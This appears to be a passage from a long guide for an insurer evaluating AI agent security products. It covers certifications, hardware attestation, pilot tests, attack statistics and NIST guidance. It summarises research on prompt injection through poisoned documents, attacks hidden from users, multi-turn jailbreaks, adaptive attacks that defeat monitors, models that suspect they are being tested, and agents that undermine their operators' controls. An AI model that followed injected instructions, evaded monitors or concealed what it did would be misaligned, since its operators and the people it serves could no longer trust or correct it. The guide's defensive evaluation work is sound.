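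| | VoiceCo | ShieldCo | CloudCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A telephone sales agent | A gateway | The company's management of AI |
| Scope the vendor chose | One agent and its four sales tools | Tool calls that go through the gateway | All AI work at the head office |
| Versions | April edition of AIUC-1, and a model VoiceCo has since replaced | AARM 1.0 and gateway 3.1, while customers now get 3.4 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, no model version |
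| Configuration | No payment tool | A rule that refuses refunds above $100 | None |
| Depth | Attacks on the running agent | Screenshots and documents for each function | Procedures and records, plus written answers |
| Assessor | AIUC, and an auditor VoiceCo chose | AARM's working group | An accredited certifier for ISO, CloudCo itself for STAR |
| Where failures would appear | Audit report and retest results | Conformance report | The certifier's report, which CloudCo keeps |

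VoiceCo will probably argue that its two agents share a language model and a filter for hidden instructions. If they do, some of the attack results carry over. But the sales agent can't pay anyone, so nobody has tried to trick it into a refund. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. If the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer will use.

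ShieldCo's gateway is only three minor releases past the version the working group reviewed, but any of them could have changed what happens when the gateway fails. The insurer also wants refunds up to $500 to go through and larger ones to wait for an employee, and ShieldCo demonstrated neither setting.

Depth is easy to misjudge from a summary. ShieldCo's screenshots may show only a refusal at the input. Saleme thinks the most common mistake in write-ups on agent security is treating such a refusal as enforcement.

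A vendor that discloses failures can also look worse than one with weaker evidence. Suppose one vendor reports that three of 400 attempts to get a false refund succeeded, and another reports that none of 20 did. The second result is less reassuring, because even if an attack works one time in ten, 20 attempts will all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

### Why the marks don't add up

The purchasing department could still try to score the offers, for example by giving each vendor one to three points for how closely the assessed object resembles the refund agent, how deep the assessment went, and how independent the assessor was.

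| | Closeness | Depth | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ShieldCo | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CloudCo | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With equal weights, the vendors tie. ShieldCo wins if closeness counts double, VoiceCo if depth does, and CloudCo if independence does, each with 9 points. The insurer can't tell from the three attestations which weights to use. The scores are also debatable, since CloudCo's three points for independence reflect only its ISO certificate and ignore its self-assessment for STAR.

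A total can also hide the lack of an essential requirement, as KeyCo's did in the product comparison. Here, none of the three vendors has supplied results from attempts to get a false refund out of its refund agent, so the insurer should treat that as an open question and ask each vendor for those results.

| Vendor | What to request |
|---|---|
| VoiceCo | The audit report and latest quarterly retest. A list of the components the two agents share. Attack results for the refund agent with its payment tool connected, including the numbers of attempts and successes |
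| ShieldCo | The conformance report, with the product version and the AARM text it used. A list of actions that don't go through the gateway. A demonstration of the $500 rule, with payment records |
| CloudCo | The statement of applicability. The risk assessment for the refund agent, including the error rate CloudCo accepts. Proof for the ten registry answers that matter most. An attack test by an outside firm |

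Shared testing criteria may eventually make such offers easier to compare. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation formed the Appia Foundation to write these criteria, along with evaluation guidelines, for AI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Even then, a vendor could submit its safest agent for evaluation and sell a different one.

### Who gains when a vendor passes

In *What to Make of AIUC-1*, security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three questions about the scheme: who sets the scope, who picks the auditor, and who has an incentive to be lenient.

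Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what they submit, including the tools and data flows. The insurer can't tell from the certificate whether VoiceCo chose its sales agent because more customers had asked about it or because it expected the refund agent to fail.

The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, says it only performs assessments and doesn't sell consulting. That removes one conflict of interest, but a dissatisfied vendor can still hire another firm the next year.

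Zeltser considers AIUC's incentives the most important issue. AIUC's roles include writing the standard, helping vendors prepare for the tests, and selling the insurance that certification makes possible. According to Zeltser, Zack Korman has argued that these roles create conflicts of interest at every step. For example, an easier standard would bring in more customers. When an agent fails the tests, AIUC loses a potential insurance customer, and the failure reflects partly on its own advice.

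Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where the rated company pays the agency. That was one reason some ratings were too high before the 2008 crash. AIUC seems comfortable with at least part of the comparison. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Rune Kvist, names Moody's ratings and SOC 2 as the models for AIUC's standard.

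### Does the insurance answer the charge?

AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to test agents strictly because it would directly bear losses on those it certifies. Why You Should Join, a newsletter about startups, reports that AIUC bases the price of its insurance on the audit. If the audit is too lenient, AIUC will charge too little for the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that mandatory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind risk assessments, whereas letting frontier AI developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest.

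This is a counterweight, but it has three weaknesses. First, it works only for certified agents that also have an insurance policy. Alpharun's AIUC-1 certificate dates from July 2025, about seven months before ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, got the first policy, so AIUC risked no insurance losses on Alpharun's agent in those months.

Second, AIUC may bear only part of the loss. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC started with $15 million from investors, which wouldn't cover many large claims. As an invented example, suppose AIUC earns $60,000 a year from certifying and insuring an agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million loss. If AIUC bears the whole loss, its expected cost is $50,000, which leaves $10,000. If it bears only a tenth, its expected cost is $5,000, which leaves $55,000 and gives it more reason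 to approve a risky agent. However, the insurers behind the policy have their own reason to demand strict tests, because they would lose money if the tests were lax.

Third, insurance gives AIUC a reason to prevent only the losses it covers. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from made-up answers. If Agent A wrongly refused refunds to policyholders who were owed them, the refusals might not lead to a claim.

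So the reply answers Korman's charge only partly, and how well it does so depends on the policy. The insurer should ask a certified vendor whether it has a policy for the agent on offer, which losses the policy covers and up to what amount, and how much of each loss AIUC pays. It should also ask who receives the money. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs' policy covers agents that its customers deploy, but such a policy can still pay only the vendor.

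### The same questions for AARM

ShieldCo also chose its own scope, since it decided which gateway to submit and which actions go through it. But it couldn't choose a lenient auditor, because only AARM's working group reviews submissions.

Incentives are a bigger concern, because the people who write the requirements also judge who meets them, and some may sell products that need the label. The Cloud Security Alliance says it governs both the specification and the conformance process. Errico co-chairs the working group, and builders can join it.

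This could bias a review in either direction. Members who want AARM to succeed have a reason to be lenient, because a longer list of conformant products makes the specification look established. A member whose product conforms has a reason to keep a rival off the list. The reviewers also don't have to pay if a conformant gateway lets a false refund through, so AARM lacks even the partial check that insurance gives AIUC.

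AARM's main safeguard is openness. The alliance says that all its conformance decisions and working group discussions are public. The insurer could look up ShieldCo's review, see who took part and check where they work. The insurer should also ask whether members must stay out of decisions on their own products and their direct competitors' products.

### Do certificates predict fewer breaches?

These conflicts would matter less if certified companies clearly had fewer incidents. Nobody seems to have published a study testing this for AIUC-1, AARM or STAR for AI, which are all new. The closest evidence is about older schemes for ordinary security.

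Cyber Essentials is a British scheme for basic protections such as updating software and controlling access to accounts. In 2026 the UK government said that organisations with Cyber Essentials had made 92% fewer insurance claims in the previous year, "proving it works". Read literally, that figure proves very little, because so few organisations are certified. The Record reported around the scheme's tenth anniversary that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate, or about 0.6%. Such a small group would make far fewer claims in total even if the scheme did nothing.

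In a speech for that anniversary, the UK government gave a more useful version of the figure, saying that organisations with a certificate were 92% less likely to make a claim than those without one. If 50 of every 1,000 organisations without a certificate made a claim, only four of every 1,000 with one would. The difference is large, but the few organisations that apply may have been more careful to begin with. The government also published an evaluation based on a survey with 606 responses from current and former users, 33 interviews, three case studies and a comparison survey. These methods depend heavily on what organisations say about themselves.

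*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) studied attestations that can be negative. Sarbanes-Oxley is a US law that requires companies to report on their internal controls, mainly to protect investors. In the study's statistical models, a negative attestation under section 404 was associated with about 8.5% more breaches, and effective controls under section 302 with 2.88% fewer, so even the most informative attestation had modest predictive value. Oddly, "significant deficiencies" were associated with about 1% more breaches, while "material weaknesses", which are more serious, did not predict breaches.

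Buyers can learn from bad results, but vendors have little reason to announce that they failed an AIUC-1 audit, so buyers mostly see the passes. AARM might be more informative if its public decisions include refusals.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, came closer to measuring cause and effect. They matched US hospitals that had attested to the first stage of "meaningful use" standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that hadn't, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but didn't continue to improve the following year. Their accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and fell later, while malicious breaches by insiders weren't linked to attestation.

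In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, an earlier study of 243 hospitals, Kwon and Johnson (2013) found that compliance didn't affect actual security in hospitals with mature security operations. Buyers may therefore learn least from a certificate when the vendor's security is already good.

Public records on agents are not yet good enough for the kind of research done on certified IT products. *sec-certs* (2023) automatically matches flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database to products certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. To do the same for agents, researchers would need public certificates that name the agent and version, and a public list of failures to match with them.

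On this evidence, the insurer could reasonably expect somewhat fewer ordinary breaches from a vendor with a recent certificate. But the studies of Sarbanes-Oxley and hospitals counted breaches at whole organisations, not cases where someone tricked an agent into paying refunds.

### What hardware can prove

Some differences between the vendors' offers are facts, such as which software version ran and which rules were turned on. A computer can record those facts in a form that outsiders can check.

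ShieldCo's gateway already signs a receipt for each decision. The signature shows that software with the gateway's key produced the receipt, but ShieldCo could have changed the software and kept the key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Hardware evidence is more like a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

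With one common kind of security chip, cryptographic attestation has four steps:

1. As the computer starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The chip combines each fingerprint with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, fingerprint). A change to any piece, or to the order, gives a different final value.
2. The verifier, a program that checks the evidence, sends the chip a fresh random number.
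3. The chip signs the final value together with that number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the value with the one it expects for the approved software.

The random number stops ShieldCo from reusing an old answer. Sokolov also put a fingerprint of the agent's recorded outcome into the signed message, which ties the outcome to the software that was running. In a small experiment, the check accepted a correct system and detected a changed model fingerprint, a replayed answer and a forged outcome. Sokolov used a simulated security chip and a placeholder for the model's fingerprint, so the experiment tested the procedure but not real hardware.

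TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a common format for records of this kind. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of TRACE and that CoSAI would host the technical work. The foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of CoSAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

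The project page for TRACE has a sample record, and ShieldCo's records could have the same fields:

| Field | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a fingerprint of the weights | Whether a policyholder can fool the model |
| Runtime | The type of protected hardware and a fingerprint of the software | Whether the software has flaws |
| Policy | A fingerprint, a version number and whether enforcement was on | What the rules are |
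| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whether the label is right |
| Tool calls | Their number and a fingerprint of the transcript | Amounts and recipients |

### Why a valid record can contain a bad policy

Suppose someone at ShieldCo sets the refund limit to $50,000 instead of $500. The record would contain the faulty policy's fingerprint and show that enforcement was on. Every signature would be valid while Agent A paid out $20,000 refunds. If ShieldCo gives the insurer the policy itself, the insurer can compute the fingerprint, confirm that this policy ran, and find the mistake by reading it. If the insurer has only the record, it can't find the mistake, because the fingerprint is a string of characters that doesn't reveal the limit. More generally, Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the evidence doesn't prove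 that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legally compliant.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and open-source safety filters inside protected hardware at AWS, so that users could verify that a filter had run when the agent produced a response. They simulated tampering 210 times, by changing the filter's code, the signed proof or the response, and the verification detected every case.

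One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, was much less reliable than the proof. It caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a response it wrongly let through would still have a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also study the open-source filter and find ways around it. The protected hardware made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, though still only $0.19 an hour.

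Hardware evidence also requires trust in other companies. Sokolov points out that the buyer must trust the hardware vendor's statements and the verifier's independence. Jin and colleagues trusted AWS to measure the code correctly. Their agent also used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, which their hardware couldn't measure. If ShieldCo's agent relies on another company's model in the same way, ShieldCo's hardware can't prove which model answered.

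Another limit is that the launch fingerprint might not change if an attacker alters ShieldCo's gateway after it starts. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes checks at launch as well established, but continuous checks on running software as largely undefined.

TRACE isn't ready for buyers to require. According to its project page, version 0.1 is a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of companies using TRACE could be far smaller.

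It could still help with one of the insurer's problems. If VoiceCo has its refund agent certified next year, the auditor could record the fingerprints of the software, model and policy that AIUC attacked. The insurer could then compare them with the records from the agent in use. If they matched, AIUC's results, including any successful attacks, would apply to the version and settings in use. Otherwise, the insurer would know to ask for a new test.

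## Testing a product before buying it

The insurer's coverage matrix for Agent B is only as reliable as the trial behind it. In a pilot, the insurer chooses the tasks, attacks and settings, which the vendor would choose in a sales demonstration. The insurer can also measure things the matrix leaves out, such as how much legitimate work a product blocks.

### A pilot for Agent B

1. The insurer sets up a copy of Agent B with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. The copy works on invented claims, and its mail server records messages without delivering them.
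2. Claims handlers choose 200 ordinary tasks from the past month, including awkward ones such as a claim with two claimants.
3. Testers write the attacks. Some are scripted tool calls in a forbidden order, and others are poisoned invoices. The testers keep a third of them hidden from the vendors.
4. The copy does all the tasks and faces all the attacks with no security product installed. This is the baseline.
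5. The insurer repeats the exercise with each candidate, using the same data and attacks and one fixed configuration per product.
6. The best candidate monitors the real Agent B for a month, with alerts on and blocking off.

Without the baseline, the insurer could credit a product with stopping attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. Suppose 300 poisoned invoices lead the unprotected copy to attempt only 12 forbidden e-mails. A product that did nothing would then appear to stop 96% of the attacks. The insurer should compare how many forbidden e-mails go out with and without the product. It should also run each invoice several times, since a model may respond differently to the same text.

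The count has to come from the mail server, not from Agent B's replies, because the replies may hide a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers usually also had to hide the attack from the user. In one scenario, the agent marks an e-mail about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary, and otherwise answers normally.

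The invented claims should look real, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The month of live monitoring is a partial check on that behaviour.

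| Measure | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attacks | Forbidden e-mails and queries that succeed, with and without the product | Crediting the product for attacks the model ignored |
| Blocked legitimate work | Ordinary actions that the product stops, and tasks that Agent B can't finish | Measuring this with blocking off and attacks with blocking on |
| Delay | Time from the handler's request to the finished task | Using the time for a single check |
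| Log quality | Attacks that a colleague can reconstruct from the logs alone | Checking only that log entries exist |

To test log quality, the insurer could give the logs of five attacks to someone who didn't see the test. That person should be able to find which document contained the instruction, which handler made the request, what Agent B read, and which rule the product applied. The insurer can then ask a question nobody had in mind during the pilot, such as whether Agent B ever wrote to a claimant about a closed claim. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes records for this purpose that a system writes once per run and later checks against policies that didn't exist when the run took place.

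### Where the 48% and 93% come from

Resilient Cyber reports 48% policy compliance for agents on their own and 93% for agents with an outside monitor. It calls the lower figure "barely coin-flip reliability". *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions, repeats both figures. Neither source explains the test's design.

The figures come from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. They built a monitor that checks each action against fixed rules before it runs, and tested it on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Each of the six tasks was meant to provoke a particular violation. In one, a customer keeps pressing to cancel a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) did each task five times with the monitor and five times without it, for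 90 runs each way.

Without the monitor: 43 ÷ 90 = 48%

With the monitor: 84 ÷ 90 = 93%

These pass rates are for whole tasks, so they reflect both whether the agent followed the rules and whether it did the rest of the task correctly. The monitored agents broke none of the rules. Their six failures were other mistakes, such as leaving a passenger off a booking. On one task, the monitor blocked nothing, and GPT-5.2 passed two runs out of five with or without it.

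The two groups also had different instructions. Only the unmonitored agents had the written policy in their prompt, while the monitored ones learned the rules from the monitor's refusals. A real buyer would probably use both a written policy and a monitor.

A revised version of the paper, titled *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, has a much better test. The researchers ran all 50 airline tasks and all 114 shop tasks four times per model, and gave both groups the written policy. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. These gains of about seven percentage points and one point on the full sets are far smaller than the gain of about 45 points on six hand-picked tasks.

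The monitor could still be valuable, since it may prevent a rare but expensive violation even if the average barely changes. In a separate test, an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, sent a top-secret file to an attacker in all five runs when only its instructions forbade it, but never did so with the monitor. The insurer shouldn't assume, though, that Agent B breaks the rules half the time without a monitor. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business software, agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of 2,640 trials. Most failures on those tasks came from agents not doing the required work properly.

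The revised paper also shows why the insurer should time whole tasks. In the customer-service runs, the median check took less than a millisecond. But in the test with the secret file, a run took 5.3 seconds without the monitor and 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with it, partly because the agent kept trying after a refusal.

### Other controls, other scores

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On similar tasks, it cut the violation rate 26-fold for an airline and 4.5-fold for a shop. The reductions fall to 14-fold and 2.6-fold if the policy is read as letting a customer confirm several actions at once. Of the 40 violations that got through in the shop, 21 broke two rules the system had failed to encode. One was about where refunds go, which is the kind of rule Agent A needs. A monitor can only enforce the rules it has been given, so the person who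 writes the insurer's attacks shouldn't be the person who configured the product.

*ActPlane* (2026) reports much worse results for three common kinds of control: a language model that judges each call, fixed text patterns, and tracking of where data came from. Each led to the right outcome in only 45% to 49% of 190 runs. The errors included both allowing actions that should have been blocked and blocking actions that should have been allowed. The paper proposes a competing system, and its test focuses on evasion methods that the researchers thought earlier tests had missed. The low scores therefore suggest that these controls are vulnerable to evasion, but they don't measure how well the controls work in ordinary use.

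Two further papers suggest that a good control can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on a tool call's values and the state of the database improved both safety and task success. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested a guide that tells the agent which step of a procedure it has skipped, and scores on telephone-company tasks rose from 0.19 to 0.61. In the pilot, the insurer should read the message GateCo sends Agent B after blocking an e-mail. Agent B may keep retrying if the message is only "Denied", while "send this to a colleague instead" gives it a useful next step.

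### How often current models follow injected text

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that is probably the best public source on prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security testing company, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

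Gray Swan uses attacks from such competitions to test newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 0.0% for agents that work through tools, as Agent B does, and 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An insurer may therefore take on more risk if it lets Agent B click through an old claims program instead of giving it a proper tool.

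The test set changed over the summer. The July figures come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder).

| Success within 15 attempts | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |

Both rates more than doubled, although the two models were the same. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. It had also changed the set-up so that an older model answered some requests, but the new attacks probably explain most of the rise. A vendor that quotes "2%" should say which edition of the test the figure comes from.

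The competition was a harsh test because attackers knew more than a dishonest claimant would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, whereas a policyholder can argue with Agent A for an hour. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. The insurer should therefore include long conversations in Agent A's pilot.

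### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a product

A fixed test set consists of attacks that worked on somebody's system in the past. Vendors can study the set and tune their products until they pass. A real attacker studies the product and looks for something it misses, so the score doesn't show how well the product will stop new attacks.

In January 2025, NIST reported that new attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. Palumbo and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which attackers who adapted their methods got past all 12 published defences they tried. In the Gray Swan competition, successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

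Anthropic's figures have the same weakness, though less obviously. The company reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to their targets, which then score worse. Leaving those models out makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that a new model's score was measured before many people had tried to break it.

Repeated contests help. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held rounds in late 2025 and repeatedly through August 2026, and has added a bug bounty for agents in production. Once the insurer has a favourite, it can do something similar on a small scale by hiring an outside tester for two or three days, explaining how the product is set up, and letting the tester adapt their attacks. The attacks held back in step 3 also help, because a product that does much worse on them than on the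 attacks its vendor saw has probably been tuned to the test.

### What a score of zero is worth

Suppose GateCo stops all of 2,000 attacks. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean run of 2,000 would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.15%

When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 poisoned invoices with no failures, the bound is about 1%. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If each scenario counts as one trial, the bound is about 2.3%.

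The trials also have to be independent. If the testers ran 20 attacks 100 times each, and GateCo reacts to the same attack in the same way every time, the insurer has only 20 independent trials, and the bound is about 14%. Even a correct bound applies only to attacks like those in the set, not to new kinds.

Small rates add up when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

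1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts don't quite follow this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 would have been 99%. Some targets probably resisted nearly every attack while others failed early, so the average rate overstated the effect of repeated attempts. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. The insurer can reduce the chance of a successful attack by limiting attempts, for example by sending a claimant's documents to a handler after the product has blocked two of them.

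### A hundred false blocks a day

A false block occurs when a product stops a legitimate action. Suppose Agent B makes 10,000 tool calls a day and a product wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 100 calls. At three minutes each, someone spends five hours a day clearing them. If the product also catches one real attack that day, the reviewer has to find it among 101 blocked calls.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with injected instructions, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a different policy, which also restricted the flow of information, the share was only 33.2%. The same monitor had slightly improved results in customer service, where the researchers had written rules for those tasks. General rules against suspicious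 data flows seem to prevent far more ordinary work than narrow rules do.

Models have a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on cyber-related coding tests, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

The insurer should set a limit before it sees any results, such as two wrongly blocked e-mails a day. At 400 e-mails a day, a month of 20 working days gives 8,000 e-mails. If GateCo would have blocked 16 of them wrongly, the rate is 0.2%, or slightly less than one a day, so GateCo passes.

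The average doesn't show whether the blocked letters were concentrated in one group. If all 16 were addressed to claimants with foreign bank accounts, and the insurer wrote no other letters to such claimants that month, GateCo would have blocked every letter to that group. Someone should read the blocked messages as well as count them.

### What a buyer can't test on a hosted agent

The insurer can't run most of this pilot on Agent A. It can't copy the agent, so it has to attack a test account on the vendor's servers, with the vendor's permission. It usually can't turn off the vendor's own protection either, so it has no baseline. If an attack fails, the insurer won't know whether the model ignored the instruction or a filter caught it.

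*guardscope* (2026), a paper about which of an agent's actions runtime controls check, points out that cloud platforms such as Microsoft Foundry enforce their policies inside the provider's service. A customer testing such a platform therefore has no separate gateway between the agent and its tools to inspect or bypass.

The customer may not know which model it is testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate that model, and that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting it or a weaker one under the same name. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, a safety filter redirected 23% of requests to an older model. This made no real difference to how often attacks succeeded, but it could in another test.

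Settings matter just as much. In the browser test, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with Auto Mode on, which adds two layers of protection around the model. Without those layers, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. The insurer should ask Agent A's vendor for results with the extra protection on and off, and which settings customers get by default. It may not get an answer, since VentureBeat found that only one of the three AI developers it compared had published such figures.

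The insurer can still test outcomes. It can create invented policyholders, have testers ask for refunds they aren't owed, and count the payments in its own payment system. If the vendor allows 500 such conversations and none leads to a false refund, the upper bound on the false-refund rate in such conversations is about 0.6%. The insurer can also send 500 honest requests and count how many Agent A wrongly refuses.

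### When to test again

A pilot tests one combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions, product version and policy. Changing any of them can make the result out of date, and it is hard to predict whether the product will then perform better or worse. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of AI-assisted responses to security incidents, added the same policy text to the instructions of two models. The share of Claude's runs with a violation rose from 36% to 87%, while GPT's fell from 54% to 47%. If an insurer tunes its instructions for one model, the same instructions could increase violations in another.

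Even a minor update can greatly change how a model behaves. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The blocks concern cybersecurity and biology, so a claims department would hardly notice the change, but a security firm could no longer use its count of false blocks from October. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it found both new models had become easier to jailbreak, and so adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

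The insurer doesn't have to repeat the whole pilot each time. For example, a new model doesn't change the results of scripted tool calls if the product applies a fixed rule.

| What has changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Agent B's model or instructions | Ordinary tasks and poisoned invoices, including the baseline |
| A tool or permission | Scripted calls, with new ones for the added access |
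| The security product's version or policy | The full set, with blocking on |
| Nothing for three months | New attacks only |

The last row reflects what happened to Opus 5, whose score worsened because the attacks changed. AIUC-1 also uses a three-month interval for its technical tests.

The insurer may not learn that the vendor has changed Agent A. It could run the same 20 test conversations every night, ten honest and ten dishonest, and compare the refunds with the expected ones. Twenty conversations are too few to measure a failure rate of 1%, but they would quickly reveal an update that made Agent A refuse every honest request or approve every false one.

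## Public-sector rules and contract terms

The insurer may learn from nightly test conversations that Agent A has changed, but only the vendor knows what it changed and when. A contract can require the vendor to disclose this. It can also give the insurer some of the powers over Agent A that it already has over Agent B, such as stopping the agent and reading its logs. Public bodies have started to write guidance and standard terms for these purchases. Much of this material is worth copying, even though most of it doesn't bind a private insurer.

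### Voluntary guidance from NIST

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page (February 2026) describes a programme of industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security tests. Its guidelines are voluntary, so vendors don't have to follow them unless a customer's contract requires it.

NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI agents, the guidance buyers will probably ask about most, aren't ready. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST plans to cover both single agents and multi-agent systems, which it describes as several agents that cooperate with limited human supervision. The insurer would need the multi-agent guidance if it ever connected its two agents.

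NIST's January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), puts agents in the last of five volumes and schedules the final versions for 2027. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases on 20 October. If a vendor claims in December 2026 to comply with "the NIST agent overlay", the insurer should ask which document the vendor means.

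The page has an unusual title because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A purchasing officer who searches only for "AI agent" could therefore miss newer federal documents.

NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published on 27 October, are more useful for now. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes them, they largely match Borah's six conditions for putting an agent into production and add that an agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The insurer could turn each principle into a question for Agent A's vendor, but it shouldn't demand a promise to meet all ten, because NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully allow that.

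NIST (2026) also has a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. A buyer could use the draft's terms to define an attack in a contract, but would have to cite the draft by date because the final version may differ.

NIST has also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they cover agents that undermine their operators' controls without being told to. Developers of frontier models are meant to use them during training and evaluation, and the steps include notifying the government. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes has an interest in the subject as co-founder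 of a security company, but the insurer still can't rely on voluntary practices for developers to get a warning about Agent A, so it needs its own notice clause.

### Terms that enter contracts through federal purchasing

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, sets rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and contracts renewed since then. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common products with some AI built in, such as word processors. The memorandum binds the agencies, and a vendor takes on duties only by signing a contract that contains the required terms.

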